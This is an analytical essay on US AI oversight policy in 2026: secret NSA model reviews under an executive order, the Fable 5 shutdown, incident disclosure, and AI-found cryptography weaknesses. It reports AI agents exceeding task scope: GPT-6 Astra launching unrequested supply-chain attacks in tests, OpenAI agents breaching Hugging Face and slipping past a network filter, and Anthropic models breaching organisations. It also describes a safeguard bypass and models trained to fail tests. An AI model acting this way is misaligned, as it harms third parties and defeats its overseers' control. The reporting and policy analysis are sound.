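The AI Incident Reporting Act, a narrower bill introduced on 25 June, might do more in the engineer's case. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), it would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, so they might have to report before anyone was hurt. De Mooy notes that the Commerce Department would have to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after a report of a serious incident, whereas SB 53 leaves that kind of notification to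 officials' judgment. But LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists only one sponsor.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This is a useful idea because testers often work under confidentiality agreements, and with a legal duty to report, their clients would no longer make that decision. The draft would also override some state laws on the same subjects, and a company that writes its own rules has obvious reasons to choose ones it finds acceptable.

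The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require AI developers to disclose much more information, and to a much more secretive agency. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their most powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to examine a model, or 60 with an extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. Josh Gottheimer, the bill's Democratic sponsor, argues that private testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace such a review. The NSA has both, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it would sometimes have a reason to keep a newly discovered hacking technique secret for its own use instead of warning the people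 whose systems are vulnerable to it.

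## A classified threshold and an unpublished framework, June to December 2026

The NSA already has a smaller version of the role that Gottheimer's bill would give it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets the agency's director decide which AI models are capable enough at hacking for the government to examine before release. The order is public, but the threshold is classified, and officials have refused to publish the rules they wrote for companies.

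### What the order provides

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build "a classified benchmarking process" and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had to consult several White House officials and the director of NIST. CAISI, the part of NIST that had been testing frontier models, has no role of its own in the order.

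The wording leaves it slightly unclear who decides what. One sentence has all three agencies determine the threshold, but the next assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, in consultation with others. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. Most commentators think it also means the director decides whether a particular model crosses it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, on that reading, the same official sets the standard and applies it.

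The agencies share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". Hickok expects participating companies to learn how their own models scored, but notes that developers without security clearances may not be told the scores, even if they built the model.

The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help the government choose "trusted partners". These organisations get the model early, mainly so they can use it to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing them.

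Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", not before its public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, reads the order the same way. Press accounts often got this timing wrong, and Semafor described companies submitting their models 30 days before release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September at the earliest, two months before the public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a three-day review would also comply, and the order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public's. De Mooy adds that nobody has defined when the review period starts, what justifies an extension,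 or what happens when the period ends.

The last clause of Section 3 bars reading the section as authorizing mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. The order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, however, and the clause does not limit the government's powers outside Section 3. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### June: CAISI stops publishing and two models go offline

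On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting CAISI and that officials had told it to stop publishing its findings. The centre had published an evaluation of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement but argued that published results help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had let American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

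There is a case for some restraint, because if CAISI published detailed hacking scores for the same models that the NSA was testing in secret, a reader might guess what the secret benchmark covered. But that can't justify a complete halt. Stopping reports on DeepSeek's model protects very little, because its weights are public and a foreign laboratory can run its own tests.

The export-control order came on 12 June. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its new model Fable 5 and a restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

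Officials acted after reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it do hacking tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same tasks and that defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

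Outsiders could not tell who was right, because the government never publicly identified a specific threat. The shutdown achieved little if the bypass only unlocked abilities that other models offered freely. If officials knew of something worse, they had reason to withhold the details, but they could still have named the kind of capability involved. The department lifted the order after 19 days. According to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, while Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. The government negotiated these terms privately and did not explain any general rule that other companies could use to plan.

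Lee (2026) reports in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also waiting for government approval by the end of June. De Mooy describes a two-week release to a limited group. Both events came before the framework existed. Section 3 is still consistent with the order's ban on licensing, but a developer that has seen a competitor lose its main product in an evening will probably not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

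### August to November: a finished framework that nobody may read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the framework with companies' staff, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that officials also planned a public event to promote the framework.

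Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026). According to people briefed at the White House, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, though nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art". Models whose weights anyone can download are excluded, even though review before release matters more for these open models than for closed ones, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. Officials may have thought that early access for trusted partners made no sense for a model that everyone would soon have, or that open models were not yet good enough to matter.

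Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It also requested the list of trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the executive order created. It sued four agencies on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) explained that the matter was urgent because new models were already going through the secret review and Congress had to decide within weeks whether to renew the legal protections that GOLD EAGLE relied on. That month, a coalition wrote a letter opposing the secrecy.

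The two sides reached an agreement in September about which documents the government would look for. On 30 October it released none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small AI news site, goes through the index that officials supplied:

- a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security from 24 May, which the government identified as the record of its legal authority;
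- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners cleared to receive a model before release.

The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were deciding who could have early access five weeks before the framework had a final text. The stated reason for withholding the messages is that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists companies submitted. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and the government clears them, which would favour organisations that already buy from the largest laboratories. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had access by August.

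The government's grounds for withholding the framework are harder to follow. In August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin 2026) described the benchmarks and thresholds as classified and the framework as unclassified. When Protect Democracy sued, a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy without claiming that all of the material was classified, saying that officials were not going to "broadcast" material to everybody merely because it was unclassified (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Yet in October the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information. In its letter, it said that release could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage" to national security, a phrase that does not exactly match the wording for any of the three levels of classification.

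The framework may have contained classified passages from the start, or someone may have classified it later. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document after a member of the public requests it, but only one document at a time and under the direction of a senior official. If people without clearances at three companies had already read much the same text in draft, a judge may want to know how it became secret.

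The other two grounds also have weaknesses. One is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects threat information that companies give the government, but officials wrote the framework themselves. The other is a group of privileges for presidential and internal deliberations. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid because the president's privilege did not cover a policy that had circulated widely within the government. The framework has circulated even outside the government. The government can answer that the 2013 directive was not classified, and judges usually defer to officials on classification.

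The public executive order already contains the outline, so it is hard to believe that no sentence of the seven pages could be released. Still, no court had ruled on these claims by early November.

### An accord in public, and a testing centre without a leader

On 29 September, while the framework stayed secret, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate and much more public agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor may well find problems that a company has missed, but the public will learn of them only if somebody publishes the findings.

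In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The White House later said Trump had also asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks.

CAISI also adopted the new vocabulary when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would work under Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre.

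AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST to run the centre as well. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped. Two former officials told AP that staff now reported informally to a White House office. Critics feared the administration would soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

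A centre with more influence might do better tests and still publish none of the results. CAISSI receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart has, so it would not produce many reports even if it were allowed to publish.

### Four things kept secret

At least four parts of the framework process are hidden, and some of the reasons for hiding them are much better than others. Public argument about the framework often treats them as one secret.

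| What is hidden | Its status | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Classified | They measure hacking ability |
| Threshold | Classified | The rough description in Axios' leaked outline |
| Procedure | Unpublished; the government now claims classification | The outline in the executive order |
| Results | Unpublished | Whatever a company or a foreign government chooses to announce |

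There are good reasons to keep the test items secret. As Hickok acknowledges, a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. It also stops developers from training on the questions, or from teaching a model to fail them so that it escapes designation. Volkswagen cheated in a similar way when it programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test, whose procedure was public, and to pollute less during it. The fraud came to light after university researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. The example therefore supports both keeping test items secret and letting somebody other than the official tester check the product.

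A secret threshold is harder to defend. Officials might fear that a developer who knew it would build a model to score just below it. But if the test items stay secret, the developer can only do that honestly by making the model worse at hacking, which is what the government wants. A dishonest developer could make the model hide its ability, but that depends on recognising the test, not on knowing the threshold. An attacker who had never seen the questions would also gain little from learning that the threshold was, say, 60 out of 100 on a classified benchmark. A description in words, such as "can take control of a defended company network without human help", would be more useful to developers and the public, and it still wouldn't reveal how to carry out an attack.

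However, if the threshold were published, a hostile government would know that any new model the NSA had examined but did not designate before it went on sale had scored below the threshold. It can often guess that already, because a covered model goes to trusted partners first and people notice a delayed release.

The White House has barely tried to explain why the procedure must be secret. The best available argument, set out by The Next Web, is that a published framework tells sophisticated adversaries what officials check and what they don't. The coalition's letter did not address this argument. The Next Web also gave the reply that an attacker learns little from knowing who conducts a review and how long it takes. That seems right, since learning how a company appeals against a designation would not help an adversary write better malware.

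Semafor's columnist offered a different defence, that the secrecy conceals very little. In this view, the government knows less about AI safety than the companies do, and the framework mainly gives officials an early look at what is coming, which could help with offensive cyber operations as well as defence. That is plausible, and a seven-page document is too short to set out an elaborate system of tests. But if the document contains little to hide, publishing it can't do grave damage. And if it is partly meant to help the NSA attack foreign networks, companies that hand over their models to protect American infrastructure have a reason to ask about it.

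Keeping the procedure secret also does commercial damage. A start-up might have a model that finds software flaws as well as a large laboratory's does. If its founders were not at the White House meeting, they don't know whether their model is covered, what information the government will want, or whether their customers could become trusted partners. A competitor that commented on the draft knows all this and can plan its launch around it. Semafor reported that people in the industry expected start-ups like this to stay out of the review because they knew too little about it. If they do, the programme will cover fewer dangerous models because of the secrecy. The Congressional Research Service had already listed refusals by major developers among the possible gaps in a voluntary scheme.

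Under Dennis Thompson's test, citizens must be able to debate whether a given kind of secret should be kept. The classified benchmark passes, since a public order announced it and people have argued about it since then. The procedure does much worse, because nobody outside the process can examine how officials decide what to withhold from whom.

Publishing results calls for more caution, because a finding about an unreleased model could expose a company's plans or help thieves identify which weights are worth stealing. The Congressional Research Service also warned that the government can collect so much information about models and their weaknesses that its own systems become a target. These risks are reasons to delay publication and leave out details, but they do not explain why the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role,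 two of the omissions that Hickok criticises. De Mooy proposes a modest minimum of yearly figures on how many models were reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended, along with prompt notice whenever the government restricts a model. The yearly figures would show whether the review had ever stopped anything, and publishing them would not help an attacker.

### Published thresholds with secret tests

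De Mooy's main proposal borrows from export control. For decades the government published limits that companies could check for themselves, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, while it kept its methods of assessment secret. Applied to AI, the process would run roughly like this:

1. The government publishes a screen, either an amount of computing power or a list of capabilities, and updates it as the technology changes.
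2. A developer whose model passes the screen submits it for review.
3. Officials run classified tests within a fixed maximum period. If they reach no decision in time, the developer may release the model.
4. They choose one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a short delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law.
5. The developer receives written reasons, with secret details removed, and can appeal to another authority.

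The comparison with encryption is helpful, but it makes the idea look more practical than it is, because a key's length is easy to measure and a model's hacking ability is not. Computing power is only a rough guide to that ability. A list of capabilities would track the danger more closely, but a developer would then have to run its own tests to find out whether it needed the government's tests. Large laboratories already run their own, but a small firm might not know how.

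If a limit is published, companies will design to it, as they did with encryption. In the 1990s American companies could readily export software with 40-bit keys, so many sold weakened products that met the limit, and their users were easier to spy on. For AI models the effect could be benign, since a model that its developer had deliberately made worse at hacking would be less dangerous, but it would also be less useful to defenders.

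The default to release is the most debatable step. It would protect developers from an agency that never answers and press officials to finish. But a 30-day limit might expire while testers were still investigating an alarming result. De Mooy would let the government extend a restriction if it invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. That is probably enough, if such a power exists. Export controls are a poor fit because they were designed to keep technology from particular users and uses.

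The Atlantic Council's version covers that kind of emergency. Congress would let CAISI conduct the safety reviews, and the Commerce Department could restrict a model only after a written CAISI finding. Before suspending a model already in public use, officials would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless there was new evidence.

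In the Fable 5 case, the proposal's time limit would have changed nothing, because the shutdown lasted only 19 days. The required written finding would have forced officials to state what harm they saw. On the public evidence they might not have been able to, since nobody had shown that anyone was using the bypass to attack people. That may be the right result for Fable 5, but a standard that requires ongoing harm would allow a shutdown too late if a model could clearly disable power grids and had not yet done so. The proposal also warns that companies may tell CAISI less if what they disclose can lead to a shutdown.

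### Outside assessors with clearances

The Federation of American Scientists proposes leaving the benchmark classified but having someone other than the NSA check it. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These two have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

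An assessor could catch errors unrelated to secrecy or politics, such as a test with too few attempts. Suppose a rule covers any model that breaks into a practice network in at least 10 of 20 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 55% would fall short of 10 in about a quarter of such tests by chance, and a weaker model with a true rate of 45% would reach 10 in about 41% of them. With 200 attempts and a threshold of 100, those error rates fall to about 7% and 9%. Any competent statistician with a clearance would point this out, but the order doesn't currently ensure that one from outside the government is involved. The public doesn't know whether the NSA makes 20 attempts or 2,000.

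The plan's weakness is that these centres depend on government contracts, many of them from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would be independent of Anthropic and OpenAI but less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. Their reports would also be classified unless somebody decided otherwise. Using cleared assessors is therefore a good way to correct technical mistakes but a poor way to stop embarrassing results from being concealed. An extra review would also take time, although the centres already have the facilities and staff.

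The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A rule could, for instance, admit any operator of a power grid above a certain size that meets a stated security standard. This is the easiest of the reforms to accept, because officials could keep the customer lists confidential and still let a rural electricity cooperative find out whether it qualifies.

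Published criteria and cleared assessors solve different problems, so the US government could adopt both. Neither would make results public. In 2026, the British government published the fullest official account of how a new American model behaved.

### The British report on GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and published results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. In 29.2% of runs in simulated environments, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside the scope of the task. (A supply-chain attack corrupts software that the victims get from someone they trust.) The rate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%.

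Astra did this more than four times as often as its predecessor. The result concerns what a model does on its own initiative, which a test of maximum hacking ability might miss. It also reached people who could use it, such as companies that let Astra write and install software. They can limit the model's permissions or require a person to approve anything it sends outside the company. An attacker learns that the model can carry out such an attack, but gets no instructions and would still have to defeat the filters.

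UK AISI stated the conditions along with the number, which matters because the number is easy to misuse. The 29.2% rate came from a simulation without filters, so it doesn't mean that ordinary customers face anything like that rate. An official who feared panic could have used the risk of misuse as a reason to withhold the result, but explaining the conditions took only one sentence.

The British example has limits. The report appeared after the first customers had the model. UK AISI also depends on American companies for access to unreleased models, so it has some reason to be tactful about what it finds. And Britain risks less than the United States by publishing, because its intelligence agencies do not run the benchmark that Executive Order 14409 created. Even so, the model was of the kind that the order covers, and UK AISI reported a worrying result about it without publishing the attack.

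In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It evidently did not prevent the British tests of Astra. But if the White House tightened the rules on sharing, Americans could lose their best public source of official test results on American models, and they would be unable to read the rule that caused the loss.

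## Late reports and withheld discoveries, June to December 2026

Astra's attack took place in a simulation, so UK AISI had no victim to notify. In other cases in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) entered the systems of real organisations, and their developers had to decide whom to tell and how soon. By December, developers and officials were also withholding findings about encryption, which could affect almost anyone who uses the internet.

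### AI agents in other organisations' systems

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, published reports on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

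On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that its staff had misconfigured. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest test three to four months after it took place. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

OpenAI reported a smaller incident more quickly, within five days. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. But the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites during the summer, and the company disclosed this only in late September.

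These delays have different causes. Better monitoring could have shortened the seven days OpenAI took to trace the attack on Hugging Face. The wait for a full public report is easier to excuse, since investigators need time and the victim may still be fixing the vulnerability. The delay that matters most to a victim is the time between when the developer first suspects its own agent and when it notifies the victim. A useful incident report would give both dates.

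No existing law plainly required that call. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly depends on death or injury, and developers report such incidents to the state, not to the victim. Data-breach laws mostly bind the organisation that held the data, so the victim may have to notify its customers while the developer whose agent broke in has no similar duty to notify the victim. American courts also recognise an older rule that someone who creates a risk of physical harm, even innocently, must take reasonable care to prevent it, but a stolen password is usually not physical harm.

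The moral case for telling the victim is much easier to make. The developer knows of the danger, and the victim is a single organisation that can change its passwords and look for damage. A private call gives attackers no information. The developer's logs may also be the only complete record of what the agent did. A company's lawyers might still advise against admitting to a break-in before anyone has established the facts, but the developer can say in the first call that its findings are provisional. It is reasonable to wait a day to confirm that the traffic came from the developer's own test, but waiting to limit legal liability would repeat what the Atomic Energy Commission did.

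A legal deadline that runs from discovery, as most of the new state deadlines roughly do, also favours developers that don't look for incidents. A company could first search its old test logs a year after an intrusion, report what it found the next day, and still meet the deadline. A rule for agents would need to require developers to check the logs of any test that could have reached the open internet.

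### Two statements about encryption on 2 December

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over a line that others can read, and lets one of them prove its identity with a digital signature. Most of the internet uses either RSA, a 1977 system that followed Diffie and Hellman's work, or a newer family based on elliptic curves. A sufficiently large quantum computer would break both. Nobody has built one, but in 2024 NIST published replacement standards, called "post-quantum" because cryptographers expect them to withstand such a machine.

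On 2 December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press story, reports that the agency called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The agency told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer algorithms. According to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*, the NSA also told them to find and remove encryption it has not approved.

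The same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with CISA and the White House cyber office. The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies gave no timelines, technical requirements or names of affected systems. The agencies expected criminals and foreign adversaries to gain similar AI capabilities in time.

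Both statements can be true. The agencies denied only that the threat is both immediate and widespread. They did not rule out a weakness that an attacker could use today against a few targets, or one that will affect everybody in several years. The statements also have different audiences. A military secret may need to stay secret for decades, so a break ten years from now is already a problem for the person encrypting it today. But a hospital administrator who read only the NSA's announcement would probably be more worried than one who read only the joint statement, and neither could tell how worried a hospital should be.

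Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cloudflare, endorsed the government's advice. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, posted: "Yes, it’s a big deal. No, we can’t give you all the details yet." NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, put out a single statement late on 3 December that named no algorithms and did not appear on its news pages (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). That day the White House met companies that had signed its AI accord and repeated that there was no immediate and widespread threat (CNA, 2026).

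The discoveries are therefore nominally secret. Officials have announced that they exist and withheld what they are.

### What the press has learned

A US official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the NSA's warning was about a different discovery from those in the cryptography papers Anthropic had published two days earlier. The official would not say which companies had reported it, according to the Hindustan Times version of the story, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

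The *Financial Times* reported that unpublished results from both OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning, according to *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German summary of the coverage. Two of the newspaper's sources said the findings do not break RSA-2048, the common form of RSA. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the newspaper that the discovery was new and sound and concerned other algorithms in use today, though he saw no immediate danger.

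Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographic software developer, suspects the weakness is in 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the traffic between programs on the internet. His guess fits the report that RSA is unaffected, but nobody had confirmed it by 4 December. It is also unclear whether exploiting the weakness would require a quantum computer. Operators may have years to respond if it reduces the computing power needed for a future quantum attack, but much less time if it works on ordinary computers. In that case, the officials' reassurance would depend on the attack still requiring too much computing power to be practical.

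### Anthropic's lattice papers of 30 November

Many people first thought the warning was about Anthropic's papers, which concern the replacement algorithms. Two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM for setting up shared keys and ML-DSA for signing messages, rely on hard problems about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Moving a little away from a grid point is easy, but finding the way back is very hard without a secret description of the grid. To save space and time, both standards use "structured" lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity an attacker might exploit.

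One of the four papers describes a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that is "asymptotically" faster than earlier attacks on some of these problems, meaning it is faster once the problem is large enough. To illustrate with invented formulas, suppose the older attack takes 2^(n/4) steps on a problem of size n, and the new one takes 2^(100√n). At a size of 1,000, the older attack needs 2^250 steps and the new one about 2^3,162. They need the same number at 160,000. At a million, the older attack needs 2^250,000 steps and the new one only 2^100,000. The new algorithm wouldn't help an attacker at the smallest of these sizes, but a designer who relied on longer keys for safety would get much less protection than expected.

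The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a team of 21 independent researchers formed that week, published an assessment the same day. The group found that using the new method against the actual standards would take far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports the group's lower bound on that computation as a 302-digit number. Independent researchers told NPR, for *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that the attack needs a machine with at least 2^1000 (about 10^301) quantum bits. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 10^80.

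Anthropic said the papers lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three raise its confidence in unstructured ones. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the review group expects someone to improve the attack soon. The group wants NIST to standardise more varied systems, even if they are less efficient. In the meantime, it recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because quantum computers could break the old algorithms with far fewer resources than the new attack requires.

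Anthropic had published a smaller set of results in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One was an attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and its designers withdrew it from NIST's competition the next day. Another was an attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that Claude took about a week to develop the AES attack and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct. Because an AI model can produce a plausible attack faster than people can check it, developers have a fair reason to delay a warning at first.

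Even the lattice papers, which threatened no system in use, caused a scare before they came out. Anthropic gave drafts to several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a breakthrough was coming but would not endanger deployed systems. Two days later an Anthropic engineer linked to the review group's website without explanation, and people online began to speculate that AI had broken the encryption protecting banks. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asks why Anthropic allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left outsiders like him to reassure people.

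His complaint is fair, although Aaronson's public reassurance had not stopped the rumours. An official sentence from Anthropic naming the affected family of algorithms might have been more effective. Once the papers were out, anyone with the training could check them, and speculation about that result largely lost its basis.

### The reported request to pause research

On 3 December the *New York Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to the summary in Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency made the request some weeks earlier, before the rumours of late November began. It wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it. Cornelißen adds from the coverage that the NSA had itself spent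 months testing cryptographic standards with AI and kept the results secret, and that OpenAI had already sealed off its cryptography work internally.

The *Financial Times* reported the same request. By 4 December neither the NSA nor the two companies had confirmed or denied it, and it was also unconfirmed whether the companies had agreed. Anthropic published its lattice papers after the request was reportedly made. If the reports are right, either the request did not cover finished work of that kind or Anthropic did not treat it as a complete ban. Anthropic had shown drafts to the government, so officials knew the papers were coming.

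There is a respectable case for a pause. If a model has found one attack on a widely used algorithm, more computing time may produce a version that needs less computation, and every researcher who sees it could leak it or expose it by accident. Replacements for the algorithm are not yet in place, so a few months without further progress on the attack would be very valuable if operators used the time to switch.

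But a pause at two companies would not stop Google, foreign laboratories or graduate students from continuing the research. It would also stop work that defenders need. People trust an encryption algorithm mainly because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, and the strongest AI models are now among the most capable attackers. The MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that such attempts "should be encouraged" for this reason. A narrower request, to stop improving attacks on the old algorithms while continuing to test the new ones, would keep much of the benefit. However, the two kinds of work may share techniques, which would make them hard to separate fully.

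The request would also go further than the NSA's arrangement with cryptographers in the 1980s. Under the system that the Public Cryptography Study Group proposed, an author sent the agency a finished manuscript and could publish it even if the agency objected. This time the agency reportedly asked companies not to look for weaknesses in encryption at all. The agency also had its own access to strong models. In August, Defense One (2026) relayed a report that the NSA was experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos. If the companies stopped looking and the agency continued, the agency would know more than anyone else about which encryption still works.

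Executive Order 13526 would not normally cover a result that a company produced with its own staff and money, but that might change if a small team works closely with the NSA. If the agency paid for the research or took control of its results, the government could be able to classify them. If it did, the employees who know most about the danger could no longer lawfully discuss it with outsiders.

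### Coordinated disclosure and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw often gives the software's maker 90 days before publishing. This has worked for encryption when one maker was at fault. Early in 2017 researchers led from a Czech university told the German chipmaker Infineon that its chips generated RSA keys that were much too easy to crack, and they published about eight months later. Estonia had put the chips in some 750,000 identity cards. Its government heard of the flaw at the end of August and warned the public within a week, without explaining how the attack worked. Cardholders then received new keys, mostly over the internet. RSA itself was sound, so a safe replacement was available, and only Infineon's customers needed it.

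The US government has a separate procedure for flaws that its own agencies know about, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which decides whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for use against foreign targets. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, the process runs like this:

1. An agency submits a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known, and recommends either disclosing or restricting it.
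2. The secretariat, which the NSA runs, notifies the other agencies, and those with an interest have five business days to respond.
3. If they disagree, their experts try to reach a consensus. A board from about ten agencies then decides, weighing defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commercial interests, and relations with allies.
4. If the board favours disclosure, the government tells the maker, if possible within seven business days. If it favours secrecy, it reconsiders the decision every year.

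The board can also choose a middle course, such as publishing advice on protection without describing the flaw. The charter presumes that disclosure is usually in the national interest, but outsiders cannot easily check whether practice matches that presumption. The government has said that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept secret.

The best-known failure involved a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA used for years. The agency warned Microsoft only in early 2017, after thieves had stolen the NSA's hacking tools. Microsoft released a fix that March. In May, criminals used the stolen tool that exploited the flaw in an attack that disrupted British hospitals whose computers had not received the fix.

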